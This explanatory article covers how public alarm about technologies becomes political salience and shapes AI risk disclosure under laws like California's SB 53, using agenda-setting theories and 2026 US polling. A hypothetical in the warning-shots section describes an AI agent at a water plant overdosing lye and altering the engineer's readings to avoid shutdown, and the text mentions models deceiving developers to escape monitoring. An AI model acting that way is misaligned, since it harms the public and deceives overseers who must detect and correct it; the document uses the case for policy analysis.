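# How public alarm about a technology becomes political salience and shapes what firms and employees disclose

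## What alarm, salience and disclosure mean

People often fear a new technology for years before any government regulates it, and sometimes no government ever does. Nuclear power, genetically modified crops and artificial intelligence (AI) have all caused widespread public worry, with very different results in law. Political scientists study how such worry turns into pressure on politicians. Researchers in economics, law and business ethics study when firms and their employees tell outsiders about the dangers of what they make. The two subjects are connected because laws that follow public alarm may require firms to disclose risks, and those disclosures may alarm people again.

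### Concern, alarm and salience

Public concern is the share of people who tell pollsters that a technology worries them. Public alarm is a rapid, widespread rise in that share, usually after a visible event, so a country can stay at 60% concern for ten years without any alarm. Political salience is how much an issue influences voters' choices and occupies politicians' attention, compared with other issues.

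Researchers have used the word salience loosely, and Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, found the concept underspecified and at times contradictory. Models of voting offer the cleanest definition. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, describes a voter who compares their own position with a politician's on each issue, multiplies each distance by a weight, and adds up the results. In simplified form the total is

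D = Σ bⱼ |Sⱼ − Qⱼ|

where Sⱼ is the voter's position on issue j, Qⱼ is the politician's, and bⱼ is the weight. The weights add up to 1, and the voter prefers the politician with the smaller D. An issue's salience to the voter is its weight.

In an invented country of 1,000 voters, 600 tell a pollster that delivery drones worry them. Of the two candidates, Ash would ground the drones, as the 600 want, and Birch would let them fly anywhere. On a scale from 0 to 10, a typical worried voter is at distance 0 from Ash on drones and 10 from Birch. On prices the voter is at distance 3 from Ash and 2 from Birch, and on health care at distance 2 from both. The voter gives prices a weight of 0.60, health care 0.37 and drones 0.03. Multiplying each distance by its weight gives Ash a total of 1.80 + 0.74 + 0 = 2.54 and Birch 1.20 + 0.74 + 0.30 = 2.24. The voter picks Birch, whose total is smaller because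 the small advantage on prices outweighs the maximum distance on drones. If 590 of the 600 have weights like these, and the other 10 care enough about drones to choose Ash for that reason alone, then 60% of voters are worried about drones but the issue decides only 1% of the votes.

With these positions, the typical worried voter switches to Ash once drones weigh more than a tenth as much as prices, though the poll on worry would still show 60%. If Birch also promised to ground the drones, both candidates would be at distance 0 on that issue, and no weight on it, however large, could change a vote.

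American opinion on AI in 2026 showed a similar gap between alarm and salience. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of voters called human extinction from AI likely, while 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. An issue with low average salience can still have influence. The political science site Good Authority (2024) describes "issue publics", small groups who care intensely about one subject, vote on it, give money and write letters. In the drone country, ten such voters matter a good deal in a close election.

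Nobody can observe the weights directly, so any poll figure for salience is a rough proxy. The usual measure is the most-important-problem question, which asks people to name the country's main problem in their own words. Wlezien objects that the answers mix how much an issue matters to someone with how badly it is going at the moment. A person can care a great deal about national defence and never name it in peacetime. Because each person names only one problem, more people may also name drones after a recession ends, even if nobody feels differently about drones. Another approach is to ask people directly how important an issue is to them. When Niemi and Bartels, in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, tested such questions from American election surveys of 1979 and 1980, they found no sign that the issues people called important weighed more heavily in their votes.

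### Warnings, accidents, demonstrations and forecasts

A warning is a public statement that a technology may cause serious harm, made before that harm has occurred on the scale feared. It differs from a demonstration of capability, a forecast and an accident. A manufacturer that flies a drone lifting 50 kilograms for the first time is demonstrating a capability, and an analyst who estimates that a million drones will be flying in five years is making a forecast. An engineer who writes publicly that heavy drones will kill people when their batteries fail over a street is giving a warning. If a drone does fall and kill a pedestrian, that is an accident, but the engineer can still warn afterward if the feared harm is larger than one death.

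A forecast becomes a warning when it predicts serious harm and someone addresses it to the people at risk. Weather forecasters run their models continuously, and according to the National Weather Service they issue a warning for a hurricane or winter storm once they are confident enough that the impact will be significant. Meyer and Otto (2016) similarly distinguish signs and indications from actual warnings in *How to warn*. A worrying test result in a laboratory's files is only a sign until somebody tells others what it means.

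Writers on AI often use the looser term "warning shot". The newsletter The Option Space applies it to any event that makes extreme future risks salient to policymakers and the public. Its examples are the Chernobyl reactor accident, the communication of danger from the ozone hole, and perhaps the release of ChatGPT, so the term covers accidents, warnings and demonstrations. Because the definition includes only events that raise salience, researchers cannot use it to ask how often similar events fail to raise it.

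Warnings often fail. In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) points out that senior officials hear warnings constantly, usually with a request for money, and learn to look for what the person giving each one stands to gain. On this account, warnings have a better chance if they state how likely the harm is, when it would come and how large it would be, and if they recommend something an official can do today. But experts who recommend something politicians consider unthinkable lose credibility.

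### Four routes by which risk information gets out

Firms usually know things about their products that outsiders do not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written to advise the state's governor, reduces the design of disclosure rules to what information is disclosed and to whom. The recipients vary a good deal by disclosure route.

| Route | Who decides that the information leaves the firm | Who receives it |
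|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | The firm, with no legal duty | Anyone: customers, journalists, investors, rivals, officials |
| Mandated disclosure | Legislators, who impose a duty | The public if the duty is to publish, an agency if it is to report |
| Confidential reporting | The firm or legislators | A regulator or industry body, which withholds it from the public |
| Whistleblowing | A current or former insider | A superior, an authority, a journalist or the public |

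All four appear in the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a law on frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models. Its preamble states that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The law therefore requires large developers to publish such a framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of information they removed and explain why.

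Developers report other information only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law, but starting in 2027 the public gets an annual digest of the incidents, anonymized and aggregated.

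These quarterly summaries are both mandated and confidential. The routes overlap because "mandated" describes whether a firm must report, while "confidential" describes who sees the report. A firm can also report confidentially by choice, as Anthropic did when it gave internal documents to the outside evaluator METR. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends expanding this arrangement. Similarly, under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), companies that sign send reports of serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. They publish only summaries of their risk reports, and only where assessing or reducing the risk requires it.

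A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reveals risk or wrongdoing that the employer has not revealed. Retaliation is the employer's punishment for doing so, which may be dismissal, loss of pay or equity, legal threats, or exclusion. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the firm is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or breaking the law. If such an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the firm must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The ban names the state Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the firm with authority over the employee or the problem as recipients, but does not name journalists.

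### The chain from event to disclosure

These terms fit together in a sequence:

event or capability gain → public concern → political salience → law → disclosure → new concern

An event raises concern only if people hear of it, blame the technology, and see it as a reason for fear. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the event will probably have to be well outside what people had thought plausible, or they will dismiss it as a fluke. According to the post, people only need to believe that AI was responsible, whether or not it was. Capability gains raise concern less reliably than accidents, because the same demonstration can frighten one viewer and make another want to invest.

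Concern becomes salience only if the issue becomes more important to voters relative to other issues and the candidates differ on it. A recession can undo a disaster's effect on salience if both happen in the same month. It is unclear whether anyone can deliberately make an issue salient. Dennison and Kriesi (2023), in *Explaining Europe's transformed electoral landscape*, argue that salience comes from trends in society and shapes what parties talk about more than parties shape it. If the same is true of technology, campaigners depend heavily on events, especially what theorists call focusing events, which are sudden harms or threats that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time.

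Salience leads to law if politicians expect to gain by acting, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and its supporters can beat the opposition during the policy window, the short period in which a stuck proposal can pass. Majority support is not enough. Good Authority cites US gun control as a broadly popular policy that a smaller, more motivated group keeps defeating.

Even a strong law may produce little disclosure. The firm must have the information, the law must require its disclosure, and the firm must stand to lose more by hiding it than by disclosing it. SB 53 caps its fine at $1 million per violation for developers with revenues above $500 million, so one fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The wording of a law also affects how much firms disclose. In the 1960s American tobacco companies had internal research on the harm from smoking, and *The California Report on Frontier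 AI Policy* describes how they successfully lobbied for a single-line warning label.

Timing is another weakness. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require firms to report an incident only after it has caused harm. Such rules produce reports of accidents but few warnings. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the developer sees the theft, but the injuries that would make it reportable may happen years later and elsewhere. SB 53 has one clear exception, for a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. International health rules, by contrast, require a government to report even a single case of smallpox.

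Every link can fail, so the whole sequence should be much rarer than any of its parts. If each of the four links from event to disclosure held half the time, independently of the others, one event in sixteen would end in disclosure. The links are surely not independent, since a disaster large enough to frighten everyone also makes it easier for legislators to act, so the true figure could be much higher. Some steps can also be skipped. A firm may publish more because customers are worried, even when no law is expected, and a whistleblower can start the sequence from inside. Governments sometimes act without a disaster, as they did when they negotiated the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties.

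Disclosure can in turn raise or lower public concern. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer who reveals that its internal models work with little human oversight may attract scrutiny from the public or regulators. They add that publishing only a summary reduces the risk to the firm's reputation, but regulators who see the details may still dislike them. A firm that shows credible evidence of good safeguards, however, may reassure people. The effect depends on what the disclosure contains and who reads it, and a confidential report can't affect public concern unless it leaks or an official acts on it. A firm that expects alarm has a reason to stay quiet, which makes voluntary disclosure less reliable when the information is most serious.

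Different kinds of evidence are useful for studying different parts of the chain. Theory can identify the conditions a link needs and expose an argument that skips one, but it can't establish how often those conditions are met. Polls measure concern directly and salience roughly, and a repeated poll can date a rise but not establish its cause. Experiments are better for establishing cause. If researchers choose at random who reads a warning, they can attribute any difference in the answers to the warning, though usually only over a few minutes and without the competing news of ordinary life. Historical cases cover the whole chain across years and show who did what, but historians tend to choose famous disasters, which are famous partly because laws followed. Statistical comparisons of many events can correct for this by including disasters after which no law followed, but countries and periods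 also differ in many other ways, any of which may explain why a law passed.

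## Theories of how concern reaches the political agenda

Psychologists who study risk have tried to explain why some accidents cause widespread alarm while people quickly forget deadlier ones. Political scientists mostly ask why public alarm sometimes leads to a new law and sometimes doesn't. Most of the main theories date from between 1972 and 1999 and were developed with nuclear reactors, pesticides and smog in mind rather than AI.

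### Why some accidents alarm people more than others

The number of deaths a hazard causes predicts public alarm rather poorly. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as newness and controllability. Most of these qualities fell into two groups, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard if they feel unable to control it, if it could kill many at once, and if the people at risk aren't the ones who benefit. A hazard is unfamiliar if it is new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated, whereas experts' ratings of risk followed expected deaths per year. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts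 ranked it 20th.

Slovic concluded that people treat an accident as a signal of future danger. They learn little about trains from a crash that kills fifty passengers, but a small accident at a reactor may convince them that something worse is coming, as Three Mile Island did without killing anyone at the time. He would therefore expect accidents involving dreaded and unfamiliar technologies to cause more alarm than other accidents with similar death tolls. This implies that as millions of people get used to AI at work, each AI accident may alarm them less than the last, even if the accidents get worse.

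Few people witness an accident, so most hear about it from scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners or friends. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn and colleagues, argues that each of these sources can repeat the news, dramatize it, leave parts out or attach blame, so alarm can grow or shrink at every step. The reaction then causes further damage, through lost sales, lawsuits and suspicion of similar products, which may exceed the damage from the accident. On this account, two physically similar accidents will cause different amounts of alarm if one gets heavier coverage or if experts argue about it in public. However, the framework includes so many factors that it can explain almost any reaction afterward, so researchers can test it properly only if they measure coverage separately from alarm.

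Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein argue in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) that people judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind, so everyone who talks about it makes it seem more likely to others. People who know little about the danger copy what others appear to believe, and some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval.

A simplified version of the copying shows how fragile the result can be. Suppose that the residents of a town state, one after another, whether the local drones are dangerous. Each starts from even odds, has a private hint that is right two times in three, and hears everyone who spoke earlier. If the first two say "dangerous", the third should agree even with a hint that the drones are safe, because the odds of danger are still 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1. Everyone afterward should agree for the same reason. If the first two disagree, their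 hints cancel out and the next pair starts again from even odds. The first pair to agree will be wrong one time in five. Because everyone later copies that pair, a town of a million is no more likely to be right than a town of a hundred.

Kuran and Sunstein would therefore expect similar communities to form opposite beliefs when different people speak first, and people to express more doubt in anonymous surveys than in public meetings. They worried mostly about excessive alarm and wanted more scientific review of risk laws. But reassurance can spread the same way: if the first two residents say the drones are safe, the rest of the town will say so too.

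### How long attention lasts

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that American public attention to most domestic problems follows a cycle of five stages:

1. Some experts and interest groups are already alarmed, but the public is not, although conditions are usually worse than they will be later.
2. The public discovers the problem, often because of a dramatic event, and is both alarmed and confident that the government can solve it quickly.
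3. People realize that a solution would be expensive, and that millions benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog.
4. Interest declines as people get discouraged, feel threatened or grow bored, and by then another issue is usually in its second stage.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though on average more than before the public discovered it.

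Downs expected a problem to go through the cycle only when most people suffer little from it, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its cause, and it is not exciting enough to hold an audience. In his examples, the sufferers were usually less than 15% of the population. A technology with many satisfied users and few victims fits this description well. Downs made the testable prediction that attention will fall while the problem is still largely unsolved. But he allowed the stages to vary in length, so an issue that has stayed prominent for ten years doesn't clearly refute him.

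Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, point out that Downs never made clear whether the public realizes the cost of solving a problem before or after the government acts. If the public realizes it before, its interest may leave nothing behind. But if the government has already acted, an agency exists with a budget and employees who want to keep their jobs, and it won't close just because voters have lost interest.

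### Policy windows and focusing events

If public attention is short, supporters of a new law have limited time to get it passed. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transportation policy in Washington, John Kingdon tried to explain why some of them succeed. He described three "streams" that flow largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem because of a statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing program. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power takes an interest. The politics stream includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organized groups. A policy window opens when an event or an election lets someone join the three streams, often an advocate who already has a favorite proposal and has been looking for a problem it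 could solve.

DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) emphasize timing. Most policy windows close before anyone uses them, and attention often moves to another problem before officials can work out a solution from scratch, so specialists may need to have one ready. If so, a law that follows a disaster should closely resemble an earlier proposal, which historians can check from documents.

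Kingdon gave disasters and other striking events a fairly modest role. According to a summary by Mowl, he found that powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences mostly reinforced concerns they already had. Thomas Birkland made events the center of his own theory in *After Disaster* (1997), and he defined a focusing event narrowly enough that researchers can decide whether a given event qualifies. It has to meet five criteria, and there is a plausible political reason for each:

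- **It is sudden.** Firms and agencies have no time to prepare a response, as they would with a harm that builds up over years.
- **It is relatively rare.** Road deaths happen daily, so no single crash seems to call for an explanation.
- **It is harmful, or reveals the possibility of greater harm.** A near miss can therefore qualify.
- **Its harm is concentrated in one place or one group.** The victims have something in common and can organize.
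- **The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time.** Officials can't settle privately on a harmless description first.

Covid-19 fits the definition of a focusing event poorly, even though it was one of the most disruptive events in decades, because it spread over months and harmed people everywhere. Birkland expected an event that meets the definition to put its subject on the legislature's agenda and to help groups already seeking change. In a later paper, Birkland (2018) called Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event too broad and questioned whether such events make it clearer what the real problem is. An event gives advocates better arguments, but opposing advocates can use it to support different ones.

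### Long stability and sudden change

According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon's framework has not easily explained why policy in many areas stays the same for decades despite the many things that could disturb it. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered an explanation based on eight American issues, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) open *The Politics of Disequilibrium* with the collapse of nuclear power's reputation. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they were just as convinced that it was dangerous.

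Between such reversals, a "policy monopoly" keeps policy stable through rules that limit who takes part in decisions and a favorable image that limits how people discuss the subject. As long as everyone sees reactors as a source of cheap power, a few committees and agencies make the decisions and can dismiss critics as uninformed. Baumgartner and Jones (2000), in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, compare this arrangement to a thermostat, because pressure in one direction produces pressure in the other. If the image deteriorates, however, more hostile agencies and politicians claim authority over the issue. Their hostility damages the image further, which draws in more rivals.

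The paper adds that such a rush can begin without anyone changing their mind about the danger. Politicians decide what to work on partly by guessing what can pass. Suppose a legislator in the drone country values a drone law at 100 points and puts the effort of working on it at 10. If the bill has a 5% chance of passing, the expected benefit is 5 points, less than the effort required, so the legislator does something else. After a fatal crash, the legislator expects colleagues to get involved and estimates the chance at 30%, which raises the expected benefit to 30 points. The colleagues are making the same calculation about the legislator, so they may all start work on the law in the same week, even though none of them values it more than before.

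Baumgartner and Jones predict many tiny policy changes, some enormous ones and few in between. If policy moved only through many small independent pressures, changes would follow a bell curve, and only about one in 16,000 would be more than four standard deviations from the average. They report that the US federal budget contains far more very large changes than random variation would produce. This fits the theory but can't show what caused any particular large change.

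Bursts of attention can help an industry as well as hurt it. Baumgartner and Jones distinguish a "wave of criticism", which can destroy a policy monopoly, from a "wave of enthusiasm", which can create one. When the public is excited about a new technology, firms and sympathetic officials can set up institutions to promote it, and these may shelter the firms for decades.

Downs expects public attention to fade, but he also wrote that the new institutions it produces "almost always persist". Baumgartner and Jones likewise expect the agencies and procedures created during a burst of attention to outlast it. They differ from Downs on how much these institutions matter. Downs thinks they have some effect on a problem that remains largely unsolved. Baumgartner and Jones think they may be the most important result of the episode, because an agency goes on favoring certain goals and certain kinds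 of information long after the public has lost interest. For example, a disclosure law keeps requiring firms to file reports even if voters no longer remember why it was passed.

Downs's own example of persistence was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government founded for its War on Poverty. Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, though two of the office's programs, Head Start and Job Corps, still exist. The wider evidence also doesn't fit either theory neatly. Peters and Hogwood counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and mid-1982 when the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. In five policy areas, they found on average 66% more of this activity after the peak decade than before it. But their first "decade" lasted under seven years and their last twelve and a half. Changes in welfare organizations rose from 1.0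 a year before the peak to 2.0 after it, while those in transportation fell from 2.2 to 1.8. Because the counts include replacements, they are better evidence of continued government interest than of any one agency's survival.

### What happens when few people are watching

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business usually wins when salience is low. He compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject that few voters follow. Politicians gain little by mastering such a subject, journalists depend on company experts to explain it, and working groups in which managers know the most make many of the decisions. If voters start to care, a politician can gain by opposing the managers, and their expertise counts for less. Culpepper contrasts takeovers with executive pay, which angered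 voters.

If Culpepper is right, the same firms, with the same money and lobbyists, will lose more often when salience rises. This is hard to test cleanly because firms may also try to keep an issue quiet when they expect to lose a public fight. Culpepper found that managers get the laws they want on issues that draw little public attention, while Kuran and Sunstein feared that intense attention produces bad laws. Both could be right about the same law. A frightened legislature might take only weeks to pass a broad duty to report "serious" AI incidents, and a committee that nobody follows might then spend two years deciding what "serious" means. If Downs is right that public attention fades, a firm that loses the vote can often wait and try to influence the committee's definition.

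### The dispute over AI warning shots

Many people who fear advanced AI expect governments to restrict it only after a "warning shot", a frightening but survivable disaster. Some say privately that they hope for one. They argue that a disaster makes an abstract danger vivid, raises its salience among people who were already uneasy, and lets everyone see that everyone else has noticed it. Birkland's theory of focusing events and the arithmetic of the drone bill give this argument some support.

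Critics, including some who campaign for a halt to AI development, reply that the public may not understand what an event means. The first reports may blame a power cut or a software fault, the developer may announce that it has fixed the bug, and by the time investigators find the real cause the public may have moved on. Some incidents really are just bugs, but the critics worry that the public can't tell which ones. A series of small incidents may also accustom people to the danger. Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) describes something similar in IST's *Q&A* (2026). In her account, humans would lose control of AI gradually, and people often dismiss the early signs in commercial systems as "glitches".

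Even a correct diagnosis could lead to a remedy that the critics consider wrong. For example, a government whose power grid suffers an AI-assisted attack may well buy more AI to defend the grid.

Other campaigners think that concern can reach the political agenda without a disaster, because advanced AI would endanger politicians themselves, and politicians take threats to their own lives seriously. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before the first explosion. But the United States used that understanding to build the bomb, and proposed international control only in 1946, after Hiroshima.

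A hypothetical incident helps show where the two main sides differ. An AI agent controls the chemical treatment of water in a city of 300,000. One Monday night it adds far too much lye. The agent has instructions to keep the plant running, and an alarm would shut the plant down, so the agent alters the readings the night engineer sees. Nine people die and 2,000 go to hospital. On Tuesday the water company blames a faulty sensor. On Friday the agent's developer says it has fixed a bug. Eight months later, investigators publish logs that show the altered readings.

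Those who expect warning shots to work would predict alarm about AI within days and a law on AI agents within a year or two. The critics would predict alarm about water, perhaps followed by a law on sensors. The theories mostly support the critics' prediction. The poisoning meets all five of Birkland's criteria, but as an event about water. On Monday night, the developer may be the only one who knows that the agent altered the readings, and when the logs come out, there is no new sudden harm. In Slovic's terms, a bad sensor is a small signal because the fault is familiar, while a machine that deceives its operator is a large one. The "bug" explanation has also had eight months to spread in the way Kuran and Sunstein describe. If water engineers have already drafted a sensor standard and nobody has drafted a rule for AI agents, Kingdon would expect the sensor standard to pass.

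Now suppose the night engineer gives a copy of the logs to a newspaper on Wednesday, and two legislators have already introduced a bill requiring a shutdown switch that no AI agent can control. The death toll is the same, but a law on AI is now much more likely. This suggests the critics are right that an event alone isn't enough. Campaigners may still need one, though, since the bill might have sat in committee for years if nobody had died. Past disasters could help settle the matter. If the event itself is the main reason laws pass, the amount of harm should predict new law whatever people first believed about the cause. If the critics are right, then among equally harmful events, laws on the technology should mostly follow those where people agreed on the cause early and somebody had a proposal ready.

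Campaigners can do part of this work before an incident happens. IST proposes five severity levels for loss of control, so that policymakers already know how serious a given incident is. The difference between levels 3 and 4 depends on whether humans could still reverse the situation. Others suggest asking politicians now which event would change their minds. Neither idea would help much if only the developer had the logs.

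### Five conditions to check in each case

Together these theories suggest five conditions that make a new law more likely after public alarm. None of the authors proposed this exact list.

| Condition | When it is present | Main theoretical basis |
|---|---|---|
| A visible event | The public and politicians learn of a specific harm or near miss at about the same time | Birkland, Slovic |
| An agreed cause | Most officials and major news outlets blame the technology, or the firms' handling of it, while attention is still high | Kasperson and colleagues, Kuran and Sunstein |
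| A proposal already drafted | A bill or a detailed expert plan existed before the event | Kingdon |
| Organized advocates | A group with staff, money or allies in the legislature was already working for the change | Birkland, Baumgartner and Jones |
| Weak or divided opponents | The affected firms have few allies, or some of them support the law | Culpepper, Baumgartner and Jones |

The first version of the waterworks case clearly meets only the first condition. The second version meets the first three, and whether the bill passes probably depends on who backs it and how hard AI developers fight it.

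Applying the list to historical cases becomes circular if a researcher calls opponents weak because they lost, or says a cause was agreed on because a law later named it. The evidence for each condition should come from before the vote, such as the date on a draft bill, newspaper reports from the first weeks, or a trade association's letters to legislators. Counting the conditions gives only a rough score because they influence one another. A clear cause can split an industry, for example, and organized advocates often write the draft bill. Several laws that passed with only one or two conditions present would be evidence against the list, as would several cases with all five and no law.

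## What polls show about concern and priority

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16% of Americans that month chose AI as an issue the president and Congress should focus on. In the same month, 1% named technology in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series. All three figures can be right because each poll asked a different question.

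### How the format changes the answer

One voter in the drone country could produce results like all of these. She cares most about prices, then health care, crime, schools and drones, in that order. If a pollster asks whether drones are spreading too fast, she says yes. She also calls drones a major factor in her vote, because she can say the same about prices. If the pollster shows her a list of issues and lets her pick five, she includes drones, but she leaves them out if she can pick only two. If there is no list, she says "prices".

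Questions about a single issue draw the highest percentages because people can agree without making a trade-off. In May 2026, 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Such questions measure public concern reasonably well, but they don't measure salience because respondents don't have to rank AI against other issues.

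Exit polls are closer to actual votes, but they don't usually make voters choose between issues either. The research firm SSRS surveyed voters in the November 2026 midterms for the Associated Press and the main television networks. It combined about 75,000 interviews by phone and online with about 25,000 at polling places, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*. Voters rated several issues separately as factors in their vote for Congress. On AI and data centers, 23% called the issue crucial and another 33% a major factor, according to NBC figures cited in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

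Those shares look small next to the ones for corruption and the cost of living. More than half of voters called government corruption crucial, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). CBS News (2026) reported that roughly nine in ten voters considered each of these at least a major factor. When the pollsters made voters pick one top issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

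Navigator Research, the progressive polling project that Boudreau writes for, lets people choose up to five issues. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 21% included AI, about as many as chose crime or taxes, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. The list in *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (2025) had 21 items, and the average person chose between four and five, so people choosing at random would have given each item about 22%. If the October list was about as long, AI had risen from near the bottom to an average position.

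Fewer voters choose AI when they can pick only two top issues. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 voters from May and June 2026, 6% did. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only about 2% of all voters both thought so and ranked AI in their top two. That is about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the share among everyone else, so in this poll the belief made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a top issue.

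| What the pollster asks people to do | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge AI by itself | Fox News, May 2026 | 77% call regulation extremely or very urgent |
| Judge AI by itself | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% say development is too fast |
| Rate each issue as a factor in their vote | SSRS exit poll, November 2026 | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| Choose five issues from a list | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 21% |
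| Choose their top two issues | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |
| Name the country's main problem in their own words | Gallup, September 2026 | 1% |

Some of the spread comes from the polls' different dates, because people were giving AI higher priority as these months passed. But The Argument's 6% and Fox's 77% come from polls only about two weeks apart.

### What the open question misses

Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts the answers into categories. For its July 2026 poll, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone. Respondents could give more than one answer and named about 1.3 problems on average. Fewer than 0.5%, or under six people, gave an answer that Gallup classed as "advancement of computers/technology". The figure was 1% in August and September. A few respondents could account for that difference, so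 these polls don't show whether AI's salience rose slightly over the summer.

The polling does rule out a large rise in the share of respondents naming AI, like the one seen for war in the Middle East. In the year of the American war with Iran, the share naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 5% in March and 8% in April.

Wlezien objects that the question mixes how much an issue matters with how badly it is going. This objection is especially important for AI because Gallup asks about problems facing the country *today*. In January 2026, 53% of voters said AI had not made much difference in their lives, and 20% said it had harmed them, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). A voter who is sure that AI will cause a catastrophe in 2035 can reasonably answer "inflation". The question is therefore likely to miss the effect of warnings, though it is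 better at detecting wars and recessions.

Gallup's coding can also undercount AI worries because it has no category for AI alone. Gallup may count someone who says that AI is taking all the jobs under unemployment, and someone angry about power bills near a data center under the cost of living. But in September only 1% named unemployment or jobs, so counting all of those answers as AI would bring its total to about 2%. Adding the 13% who named the cost of living would bring it to 15%, still below the 16% who chose AI from Navigator's list that month. Most of the gap between Gallup and Navigator must therefore come from the question format, though a few AI worries could also be among the answers of the 30% who named the government or poor leadership.

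### Old concern and new priority

Americans were uneasy about AI years before many of them wanted Congress to make it a priority. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes an August 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI by December 2025, up 7 points from two years earlier.

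Americans who saw AI as a high risk to society mostly gave reasons other than extinction. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% of adults rated the risks for society as high or very high. When Pew asked those people for their main reason, 27% said AI would erode human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. False information was mentioned by 18%, and 17% mentioned whether people could control AI.

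Concern then changed little during 2026. In January, 6 in 10 voters told Fox that the use of AI was moving too quickly, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. The polls used different samples and wording, so a gap of a few points means little. Still, neither result suggests public alarm.

AI did become a higher priority. The share choosing it among Navigator's five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. That is about half a point a month until August and five points a month afterwards. Each poll had around 1,000 interviews, so chance alone would rarely produce a five-point rise from so low a level, let alone two in a row. Declining concern about the largest issues doesn't explain the rise, because over the same ten months inflation went from 57% to 61% and jobs and the economy stayed at 44%.

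Salience can evidently rise even when alarm does not. Many people who already thought AI was dangerous seem to have decided that the government should deal with it now. Kingdon found something similar among officials in Washington, where dramatic events mostly reinforced existing concerns. If the incidents and warnings of summer 2026 had an effect, they probably changed priorities more than beliefs.

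However, the rise began before the summer, which may have sped it up. In a January 2026 survey of 8,559 people, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other over the previous year.

Surveying the same people twice gives a better test of whether beliefs changed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares polls from February–March and June–July 2026, with 1,241 people taking part in both. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%. Neither change was statistically significant. The share who had heard a lot or a great deal about AI also stayed about the same, going from 45% to 43%. But opposition to new data centers in their own area rose from 49% to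 61%, far more than chance would explain.

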